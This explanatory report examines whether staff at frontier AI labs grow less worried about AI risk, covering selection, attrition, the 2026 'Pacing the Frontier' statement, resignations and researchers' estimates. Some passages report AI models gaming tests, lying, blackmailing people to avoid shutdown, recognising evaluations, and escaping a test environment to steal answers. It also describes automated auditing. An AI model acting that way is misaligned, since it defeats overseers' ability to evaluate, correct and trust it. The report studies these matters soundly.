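# Do employees of safety-focused AI labs become less concerned about AI risk over time?

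## What is the worry about people who join AI labs?

A frontier AI company, or lab, builds the most capable AI models of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and *What should you do next?*, a 2026 guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also lists SpaceXAI. Many people who work on these models, including some who run the labs, think the technology could go catastrophically wrong. In this report, AI risk means the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control or another catastrophe on that scale.

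Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes two problems that worry researchers inside the labs. One is that a system's goals or behaviour may diverge from what its developers intended (misalignment), perhaps in ways that only show once the system has more autonomy. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors and each generation builds the next faster than people could. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing such development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of a "need" to pace development,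 according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A safety-focused lab is one that publicly acknowledges catastrophic risk from AI and employs teams to reduce it, whether or not they succeed. In 80,000 Hours' career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, rewritten August 2024), OpenAI, Anthropic and "to some extent" Google DeepMind met that description. Meta did not, and its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, was a prominent sceptic of such risk. A later Meta chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July 2026 statement, so which companies fit the description can change.

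Some people who think the labs take AI risk too lightly go to work for them anyway, partly because much of the technical safety, policy and security work happens there. 80,000 Hours also points out that employees may get stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than they would outside.

Joe Carlsmith is one such person. He worked for almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, much of it on catastrophic risk from AI, and moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the intended character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he called himself "substantially more worried" about existential risk from misalignment than the median person at his new employer. He put the probability that the kind of technology Anthropic builds destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and wrote that no company has an adequate plan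 for building superintelligence safely. He joined because he thought he might be able to help most there. But he also warned that a company can be an echo chamber, that people are "quite epistemically permeable", and that working there might distort his views.

### The argument in the 80,000 Hours review

The review makes the case in a few sentences, which contain four separable premises.

The first claim is that jobs shape people. 80,000 Hours lists character alongside skills and connections as something a career builds, because attitudes and beliefs affect what someone does for decades. Hardly anyone would dispute this general claim, but it is weak because it leaves open how much people change and in which direction.

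The second premise is that some of this shaping happens without good arguments. According to the original 2023 version, which 80,000 Hours also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, you might change your mind "without ever encountering an argument that you'd currently endorse". You could come to think safety matters much less purely because the people around you think so. The 2024 version adds that colleagues may also have good arguments, so your beliefs could improve.

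80,000 Hours has in mind a reader who joins a company thinking that it doesn't take AI risk seriously enough. If the people around that reader share the company's view, the social pull is towards less concern. The review doesn't support this step well enough. People mostly absorb the views of the colleagues they spend time with, and a newcomer to a safety team may spend that time with people who are just as worried. Carlsmith lists colleagues with a similar focus among the benefits of joining a company that already employs many safety-minded people. A newcomer to a product team would face a different pull, even at the same lab.

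The last premise is that if you were right about the company, moving towards its view makes you more wrong. 80,000 Hours calls this "probably a bad thing", and the "probably" is needed. Suppose a newcomer puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and her colleagues put it at 5%. If the right figure is 30% or higher, moving towards their view makes her less accurate. But if it is 10%, she was right that her colleagues underestimate the risk, and she would still be more accurate after adopting their view entirely (off by 5 points) than she was on her first day (off by 20). So the premise holds only if her own estimate is also closer to the truth than the lab's. One can reply that underestimating the risk is worse than overestimating it, and that a company building this technology should prefer staff who err towards caution. That seems reasonable, but it is a different argument from the one about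 accuracy.

Whether employees stay concerned about AI risk matters outside the lab partly because they can act as a check on the company. 80,000 Hours suggests that they can become part of an organisation's "conscience" by complaining internally, blowing the whistle or resigning, though it advises against taking a job mainly for that purpose. Somebody who joined as a check on the company and then came to share its outlook would no longer be much of a check, and might not notice the change.

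### From "increasingly concerned" to "at least somewhat concerned"

80,000 Hours changed its wording between the two versions of the review on how much this should trouble a prospective employee. In 2023, its impression was that leading labs were "increasingly concerned about the risks", which made the consideration "less important". In August 2024, its impression was that leading companies were "at least somewhat concerned", which made it "unlikely you'll do a total 180 on your views".

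The earlier sentence describes a trend: the labs were moving towards the worried newcomer, so there was less distance to be pulled. The later one only sets a floor. Someone who does nothing but soak up the opinions of somewhat concerned colleagues should end up somewhat concerned, and so probably won't finish by dismissing the risk. That leaves room for a large move short of dismissal, and the phrase "less important" has gone. (Whether a total 180 really is unlikely depends on what has happened to actual people, which is a separate matter.)

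Between the two versions, in autumn 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, and he returned after employees threatened to leave. Then, in spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling very capable systems, resigned over what they described as a lack of support, and the company dissolved the team. 80,000 Hours saw these events as a sign that OpenAI was investing less in safety than many had thought. The events would make most people hesitate to write "increasingly concerned" again, though 80,000 Hours doesn't link them to the changed sentence.

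80,000 Hours based both versions of the review on surveys of people it regards as experts and its own impressions of the labs, rather than on measurement. It used two surveys for the first version and three for the second. It also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

One of the surveys, 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, is public. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that also make AI more capable. Eleven answered, and two of them brought up changes of belief without being asked about them.

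The first of them wrote that you should always assume your environment affects you psychologically. In this person's experience, people at such labs "systematically have or develop views" that making AI safe will be fairly easy, and the person guessed that motivated reasoning and conformity explain much of it. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more favorably when it supports a conclusion you have reason to want. The phrase "have or develop" covers two different situations. If lab staff already held relaxed views when they applied, the job didn't cause those views.

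The other respondent warned of "value drift" and sketched a career in which someone joins OpenAI or DeepMind to build skills, makes friends among AI researchers, comes to admire the systems, and ends up agreeing that AI risk is overblown. The story is plausible, but it is a prediction and doesn't describe anyone the respondent knew. They said only that they "would not be surprised" to hear it. The review's evidence is therefore one informed person's observation, another's expectation and an organisation's impression. That is enough to take the worry seriously, but not to estimate how common or how large such changes are.

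### The three parts of concern

Taking AI risk "less seriously" could mean at least three things: thinking a catastrophe is less likely, giving it less weight against other matters, or being willing to do or give up less because of it.

One part of a person's concern about AI risk can weaken while the others stay the same. An engineer might join a lab believing that the chance of catastrophe is 15%, that no other issue in AI matters as much, and that she will resign if the company ever releases a model before finishing its safety tests. Three years later, she still gives the same estimate and ranks the issue first, but when the company cuts a round of tests short to meet a launch date, she stays. Only her willingness to resign has changed, so a survey asking for her probability of catastrophe would not detect the change.

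Carlsmith describes similar differences between himself and Anthropic. He is more worried about misalignment than the median employee, and he expects to emphasize it more relative to other threats, such as authoritarian governments armed with AI. He also thinks it plausible that he would push harder for regulation than the company does. Anyone checking in 2030 whether the job had changed him would have to look at all three, since either his worry about misalignment or his support for regulation could fade without the other.

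### Drift, learning, selection, attrition and socialisation

If a lab's employees are less worried about AI risk than comparable people outside the lab, several processes could explain the difference, and most don't involve anyone being corrupted.

People who change their views after joining a lab have learned if the change came from evidence or arguments they would have accepted beforehand, and drifted if it came from their surroundings or incentives instead. Someone who becomes less worried because a safety technique succeeded in trials she had said would convince her has learned. If she becomes less worried because worrying is awkward at dinner with colleagues, she has drifted. Carlsmith deliberately leaves room for learning, and doesn't promise that his views will stay as far from his colleagues' while he is at Anthropic. Both learning and drift can also make someone more worried. 80,000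 Hours notes that working close to the systems may give someone a much better grasp of the risks.

Selection refers to differences that existed before the company hired anyone. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on how companies can act against their staff's wishes, includes a simple model in which an action carries a 10% chance of extinction and people's estimates of that chance vary at random. The company hires only people whose estimates are low enough for them to find the action acceptable, so every employee sincerely believes that the company is behaving well, even though no one has changed their mind. Applicants also do some of the sorting themselves. In the comments, leogao, an OpenAI employee, guessed that the effect is "very real" at OpenAI because many people who fear extinction from AI refuse to join.

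Attrition changes a group's average view when people with certain views are more likely to leave. If five of ten employees put the risk at 20% and the other five at 4%, the average is 12%. If three of the more worried employees resign, the average falls to just under 9%, even though nobody has changed their mind. According to leogao, people who care a lot about the risk do often become very stressed and leave, largely because of the stress. This is one insider's guess about one company, though an insider is well placed to see colleagues leave.

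Hiring may outweigh every other influence on a lab's average opinion. In the same discussion, leogao says that OpenAI has roughly doubled in size every year he has worked there. When a company doubles in a year, at least half its staff have been there for less than twelve months. Its average opinion then depends mostly on whom it has just hired, and is weak evidence of how several years at the lab change a person's views.

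Socialisation is the process by which newcomers take on the views and habits of an organisation. It can change their views through both evidence and social pressure, since the same senior colleague may explain a persuasive experiment and roll his eyes at a "doomer". Evidence that a lab socialises its recruits would therefore show that the job changes people, but not whether it changes them for bad reasons.

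### The comparison that would settle it

Asking people how concerned they are about AI risk before they join a lab, and again some years later, would be far better than what exists now. It would still give a misleading picture of the job's effect, because other events during those years can also change their concern. Nolan reports that in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. News like that can raise concern inside and outside the labs at once.

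To tell whether working at a lab changed someone's concern about AI risk, we need to know what the same person would have believed after the same years spent elsewhere. Suppose an engineer put the risk at 20% when she joined in 2024 and puts it at 22% now. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the job made her slightly more worried. But if she would have reached 30% at a university, the job lowered her estimate by 8 points. Conversely, a person whose concern fell at a lab might have seen it fall just as far anywhere, because the evidence supported a lower estimate.

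"Elsewhere" also needs defining. The alternatives that 80,000 Hours recommends include government institutes, academic groups and nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Some of those places are full of people who worry about AI for a living, and working there influences people's views too. One commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* argued that people should plan for the bias that comes from spending most of their time with colleagues who agree, and added that this applies to AI pessimists as well. A lab employee might look badly affected compared with how she would have turned out at a safety nonprofit, but hardly affected compared with how she would have turned out had she stayed at an ordinary software firm.

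Nobody can observe how the same person's views would change both with and without a lab job, but researchers could compare similar people. They could survey people who hold job offers from labs, then follow both those who accept and those who decline. Because worried people are more likely to decline, researchers would need to compare people who gave similar answers at the start. Applicants who narrowly missed an offer would be an even better comparison group, since they wanted the job. Either design would estimate how much the job changes people's concern, though researchers would also have to ask about people's reasons to separate drift from learning. No known study has followed the same lab employees' views over time, with or without a comparison group.

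## How worried are lab employees in 2026?

In 2026 many lab employees said publicly that AI might soon advance faster than people could control, and a few gave alarming odds of human extinction. These statements are strong evidence that some employees are worried, but weaker evidence of how worried the typical employee is, because people choose whether to sign a letter or post on X.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

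*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement to the US government, says that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that nothing guarantees this. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and the signatories see a real risk that AI will then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They write that society may need the option to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist. So they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

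The "Pacing the Frontier" petition had 1,134 signatories late on 28 July, the day it went public, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Two days later it had 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). On 4 August, US congressman Gottheimer put the number at more than 1,300 in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Most of these people had therefore signed by the end of the first day.

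akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the list from that day, counted the signatories by employer. The third column below follows from those counts. The last one comes from Andrew Trask, who compared slightly later counts with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatories, 28 July | Share of all signatories | Estimated share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
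| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | no estimate |

Trask's figures, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, are rough. Trask counted 546 signatories among 5,567 employees at Anthropic, 350 among 10,473 at OpenAI, and 199 among 10,219 at Google DeepMind. The DeepMind count overstates its share because some of those signatories work elsewhere at Google, including in its cloud business. Anthropic's share could be higher than Trask found. TrueUp, a website that tracks technology companies, puts Anthropic's staff at about 4,000, which would mean nearly 14% had signed.

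Not signing doesn't show that someone is unworried. Some of those people may not have seen the statement in time, and others may dislike open letters or distrust the US government. A very worried employee could also have refused because the request was too mild.

Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, but this gap is hard to interpret too. Anthropic may attract more worried people, or signing may have been easier there because the chief executive and several co-founders also signed.

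### What a signature is evidence of

The statement gives no probability of catastrophe, so someone who puts the risk at 2% or at 60% could sign it. thezvi, who strongly supports the statement, thinks the organisers worded it broadly on purpose, so people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. The organisers asked for preparations without calling for a slowdown now, and they didn't spell out the threat to human survival.

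Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that is very pessimistic about AI, objected to this breadth because "emerging risks" could refer to today's models breaking out of test environments or to future machines replacing humanity. thezvi thinks the additional signatures justify the ambiguity. But it is a serious problem for anyone using the list to measure concern about extinction, since nobody knows which danger each signatory had in mind.

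The signatories' comments differ widely, even within OpenAI. Leo Gao, quoted earlier as leogao on hiring and stress, described a deadly race in which survival depends on coordinating to slow down. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misalignment, wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for it. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

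Most of these people also risked little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, as Axios reported. An employee of either company who signed was agreeing with management, so the signature is almost no evidence of what that employee would give up because of AI risk. The list includes both Amodei and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest six weeks later. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, so some may have thought signing could hurt them. Others may have wanted to keep their names off a public website.

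A signature is good evidence only that the signer takes the possibility of losing control of AI seriously enough to want governments to prepare for it. Signers outside the safety teams include recruiters, sales staff, and researchers who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. So someone who joins a product team at one of these companies might well have some colleagues who share this concern, though perhaps not many.

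### Hubinger's estimate and Marks's remark

Two Anthropic researchers were much more explicit in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported his post alongside one by Samuel Marks, who works on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

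Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He also said that many employees desperately want to slow down and that this was the intent of the July statement. The statement's text supports either his reading or the weaker ones from Ball and Wildeford.

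Hubinger's estimate isn't unusual among prominent people in AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Amodei's estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome as 10% to 25%. It gives 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field who is now one of its best-known critics. Hinton also said that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10% estimate inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If so, a move from 10% to either 7% or 13% over two years at a lab might mean nothing.

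Some critics dismissed the warnings as marketing, arguing that Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public and that a product that might end the world must be powerful. This may explain some of what executives say, but it explains Hubinger's post poorly, since few companies would advertise that they have no plan for making their main product safe. Axios conceded that nobody can verify such warnings, but its journalists had talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months, and wrote that these people had sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned". This is among the few pieces of evidence about a trend, and it suggests that concern is growing. However, it is informal, and the models also changed during those months, which could explain the increase.

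Marks's remark is more directly relevant to whether lab jobs make people complacent. If they did, one might expect senior staff to be less worried than junior staff, since they have usually been there longer. But Marks gives no figures, and because he works on a safety team, he may mostly meet the senior people who care about safety. thezvi noticed that far more than 4% of the best-known employees signed the July statement, which fits what Marks says, but also thought that the organisers had concentrated on senior people.

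If Marks is right, senior employees may have learned something that junior ones haven't, because they see unreleased models and have watched several generations of AI exceed expectations. Or the company may tend to promote worried people, which would be natural if its leaders are worried themselves. In that case, the promoted employees could have held the same views since their first day.

Or the senior employees may mostly be early hires, who were more worried from the start. This explanation deserves a lot of weight because Anthropic has grown so fast. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that it had grown from 85 employees to 300 within a year, apparently 2023. TrueUp estimated that it had 4,000 in 2026, up 171% from roughly 1,500 twelve months earlier. On these figures, more than 60% of the staff had been there for less than a year, and fewer than one in twelve could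 have been among the first 300. People who joined Anthropic when it was small and unusually preoccupied with AI risk probably differed from those who joined when it was one of the most valuable companies in the world.

The early-hire explanation could hold even if the job makes everyone less worried. Suppose the first employees put the risk at 40% when they arrived and now put it at 25%, while this year's recruits arrive at 10%. Senior staff would be more concerned than junior staff, as Marks says they are, even though their own concern had fallen.

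Separating these explanations would require comparing people who joined in the same year. If those later promoted were already more worried when they arrived, promotion explains the pattern. If everyone who joined that year became more worried, the cause is more likely to be learning, socialisation, or events that worried people everywhere.

### What lab researchers said in private

People may say different things in private than in public. Jasmine Sun, a writer who documents the culture of Silicon Valley, has talked off the record with researchers at the frontier labs, for about an hour each, and asked how optimistic or pessimistic they were about AI. Some were friends or acquaintances and others were strangers. She described the conversations in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026). It was recorded in early June, before OpenAI's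 models broke into Hugging Face, so the researchers weren't reacting to that.

Sun told 80,000 Hours that it is "not an uncommon belief" among lab employees that AI has a 10% chance of "killing everybody or something like that." When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea. They expected mass job losses within a few years.

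She then asked why they were building it. The most common answer was that the benefits, such as an end to disease, very cheap goods and much longer lives, would be worth the risk. Many also believed that somebody would build superintelligence anyway, so they might as well take part and try to make it safer. Some wanted a financial stake in the future as well. Marks similarly says the companies carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible developers.

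These answers help explain how someone can believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and keep working at a lab. Believing that a rival would build the same system anyway, with less care, could also make a researcher less willing to resign without changing her estimate of the risk. That belief may be correct, but it is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep the job, and Sun's interviews don't establish whether people held it before they were hired.

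Sun also met a smaller group, including some influential people in AI, who didn't much care whether humans stay in charge. One man at a conference said he worried more about "the monkeys" (humans) still running things after human-level AI arrives. Somebody like him could think humans will very probably lose control and hardly worry about it. Sun doesn't believe this view is common at the labs.

Her interviews are useful because nobody was speaking for an employer. But she describes impressions and gives no counts, so "not uncommon" might mean a tenth of the researchers or half of them. Her friends in San Francisco also may not resemble the rest of the staff.

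### How lab researchers compare with other experts

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) grouped the people they interviewed by employer. They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier labs (a category that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four had left such labs, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

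Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those with little concern about it were mostly academics. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles and were more sceptical that progress would become explosive.

The interviewees gave several reasons for the difference. Everyone at a frontier lab said that discussions about AI improving itself were regular and encouraged at work. One lab researcher was impressed by how openly the leaders raised the dangers. A PhD student said that raising the same ideas at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former lab researcher thought the difference arose because people inside the labs had repeatedly seen arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. Others pointed to selection,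 since strong believers often leave academia for the labs. Some sceptics noted that labs have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

If this pattern is general, someone who moves from a university to a lab may hear more about AI risk from their new colleagues than from their old ones. The social pull would be towards more concern, the opposite of the effect discussed in the 80,000 Hours review. The same might be true of someone who comes from a start-up. Sun says that "doomer" is an insult among investors and founders, but less so at the labs, where many such people work.

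This result is tentative because it comes from seven lab researchers and nine academics, and two or three different volunteers could have changed it. Field and colleagues recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme, which probably brought in more people who worry about AI. They also didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe, and a researcher can be confident both that AI will soon improve itself and that this will go well. So the interviews are better evidence that lab employees take powerful AI seriously than that they fear it.

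Some experts who worry about AI are concerned about risks other than extinction. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) each chose the three areas of risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular area, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and dangerous capabilities of AI systems (21.6%). Some of these dangers could lead to a catastrophe on the scale relevant to this report, but most could also do serious harm well short of that.

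Lab employees can also be compared with people whose main concern is existential risk. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders and thinkers in that field answered a survey and let the organisers publish their answers. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. One would expect this group to be worried, because the organisers had invited people who already work on such risks.

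This 25% and Hubinger's 10% measure different things, so they don't show that even the most worried lab employees are calmer than their counterparts outside. The summit question covered both extinction and permanent loss of control, from any cause, including nuclear war. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely. Hubinger was talking only about AI killing everyone within ten years, and he gave "above 10%" as a lower limit. A 10% chance in every decade would add up to more than 50% by 2100. But if nearly all the danger falls in the years when AI first overtakes people, his figure for 2100 might be only slightly higher than his figure for the decade. He could therefore be more or less worried than the median summit respondent.

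### How a lab's average can fall when nobody changes their mind

Even someone who surveyed a whole lab every few years could mistake attrition for a change of mind.

Suppose a hypothetical lab has 100 new employees. Fifty put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and fifty put it at 5%, so the average is 17.5%. Over the next few years nobody changes their mind, but the worried employees find the work harder to live with. Twenty of the worried employees leave, compared with only five of the others. The lab now has 30 people at 30% and 45 people at 5%, so the average has fallen to 15%.

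The median would fall much further, from 17.5% to 5%. The starting figure is halfway between the two groups' estimates, but after the departures most of the remaining employees belong to the less worried group. A newspaper could truthfully report that the typical employee's estimate had dropped by more than two thirds, even though no employee had changed their estimate.

A journalist who interviewed the 25 people who left would find an average estimate of 25%, ten points above that of the people who stayed, and could easily conclude that working at the lab had made everyone who remained less worried. Hiring can lower the lab's average further. If the lab then doubles in size by recruiting 75 people who put the risk at 5%, its average drops from 15% to 10%.

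If worried employees left faster than others, a lab's longest-serving employees would tend to be less worried than its newest ones, provided each year's recruits arrived with the same mix of views. Marks reports roughly the opposite. Either worried people aren't leaving much faster than others, or something else, such as learning or the unusual views of the early hires, more than offsets their departure.

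## Have people changed their minds after joining a lab?

Some people have changed their minds after joining a lab, in both directions. David Robinson doubted talk of an AI catastrophe when he joined OpenAI in 2023, but could not rule one out when he resigned in autumn 2026. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that he had never been so optimistic about alignment. Most other well-known cases are harder to interpret, often because nobody knows what the person believed before taking the job, or because the person left for some reason other than a higher estimate of the risk.

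### People who became more worried

Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), Josh Marshall describes Robinson's earlier views after watching a long interview with him. Robinson said he joined OpenAI with roughly the outlook of people who distrust both AI's boosters and those who predict doom. After three years there, he could no longer be sure that the arguments for catastrophic risk were wrong.

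This is a fairly small change, from doubt to uncertainty, and the evidence for it depends on Robinson's memory of what he thought in 2023. People often misremember their old opinions, and a warning sounds more persuasive from a former sceptic. Still, few other lab employees have said what they thought when they joined.

Marshall also had the impression that it is hard to spend three years somewhere without absorbing many of its assumptions, and thought he could hear some of them in how Robinson discussed "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". If he is right, some of Robinson's new concern came from absorbing those assumptions, and his views drifted in the opposite direction from the one 80,000 Hours warns about. But Robinson also had good reasons to change his mind, since his job was to document what each new model could do and how it might fail.

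He resigned mostly because of how OpenAI works. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that the company relies on trial and error, releasing systems and improving the safeguards when something goes wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He thought his colleagues were smart and well-meaning but that the company was rushing from launch to launch without enough care. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems and working more with outside testers.

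The computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed in a different way. He spent two years on leave at OpenAI, where he worked on watermarking, a way of marking AI output so that others can recognise it. Near the end of that leave, in 2024, he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he would certainly go on thinking about how to prevent AI catastrophes, a subject he had mostly avoided for 15 years. So he was giving the issue more weight, though he didn't say a catastrophe had become more likely. ChatGPT also came out during those two years and led many people who never worked at a lab to start thinking about AI risk.

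When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he had previously believed that general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He left so that he could speak freely about the risk. His decade at the company evidently hadn't made him complacent, but he was already one of the most famous scientists in his field and had less need than a junior engineer to agree with his colleagues or keep his job.

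### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. In September 2026 he resigned with a post accusing both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

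He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Reports at the time suggested that Anthropic might soon list its shares at a valuation approaching $2 trillion, so waiting until November could have made him a lot of money. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company at least as harshly, so it is hard to explain his resignation as an attempt to profit from them.

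Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon means what he says, but not that he is right about the risk or that his views changed. The news reports on his resignation don't say what he believed when he started at OpenAI. He may have arrived very worried and stayed that way, or become worried through the work.

Either way, his case counts against the idea that lab jobs reliably make people complacent. He spent most of the three years at OpenAI, where, as he put it, staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". 80,000 Hours worries about situations close to this one, but he came out of it alarmed.

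He described Anthropic quite differently. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he thought its staff understood the risks well but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because no rival would act as responsibly. He told Axios that he sometimes saw "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead.

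Coxon also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected it to, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He finally left because of that pressure and the growing difficulty of monitoring the models, which now often recognise when they are being tested.

### People who left for other reasons

Some people resign from safety teams because they have lost trust in their employer, as several did at OpenAI in 2024. Their resignations can be mistaken for evidence that they had come to see AI as riskier.

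Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, left in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that he had concluded management wasn't going to give his team the resources it had promised. He joined Anthropic later that month. None of this suggests that he had come to think alignment was harder, and he is unlikely to have moved straight to a competitor if he believed that no company should build advanced AI systems.

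Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He was already worried about advanced AI when he joined, and had written about its dangers for years. He said he quit because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. What he learned there was mainly about OpenAI itself, though losing confidence in a company that might build AGI can also raise someone's estimate of the overall risk.

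Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, had left by late August 2024. It's hard to tell from a list of departures why each person left, because people change jobs for many reasons, even at a company in crisis.

Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 letter shows how easily people can misread a resignation. News coverage concentrated on the line "The world is in peril." In the next sentence of the full letter, which he published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote that the peril comes "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a whole series of connected crises. He had joined Anthropic two years earlier to contribute to AI safety. He wrote that he had achieved what he wanted there, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and that he hoped to write and perhaps study poetry.

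He did criticise the company, writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he included himself and society in that. He does not say in the letter that he had come to think an AI catastrophe was more likely. The letter is better evidence of how pressure at a lab can affect people's willingness to act on their concern, which he noticed in himself and admitted more openly than most employees do.

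Some people leave labs for reasons unrelated to extinction. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, left in March 2026 because of the company's contract with the Pentagon. She was concerned about surveillance and autonomous weapons (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*). These are serious concerns, but someone could share them while thinking that AI will never escape human control.

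### Jan Leike's growing optimism

Leike's later writing is the clearest public case of someone becoming less concerned while working at a lab. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he says he has been optimistic since at least 2022, became "pretty nervous" in early 2025, and was more optimistic than ever by January 2026.

Leike was nervous about reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. Developers were using much more of it, and some researchers had long feared that it would teach models to pursue their own goals and deceive people. The early results looked bad. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the models he discusses would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. He wrote his colleagues a memo about his concerns, but now says it "didn't age well".

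He changed his mind largely because of automated auditing. Researchers give one AI model a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming people. The auditing model tries to get the tested model to misbehave, and a third model judges the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Fairly simple changes to the training data were enough to almost eliminate blackmail and similar behaviour in the tests.

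One objection is that the models may have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Leike's team looked inside Opus 4.5 to estimate how much this mattered, and removed a set of training data that had made the model more suspicious of tests. The model then recognised tests less often and misbehaved less. Leike concluded that test awareness explained only a small part of the improvement, though he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

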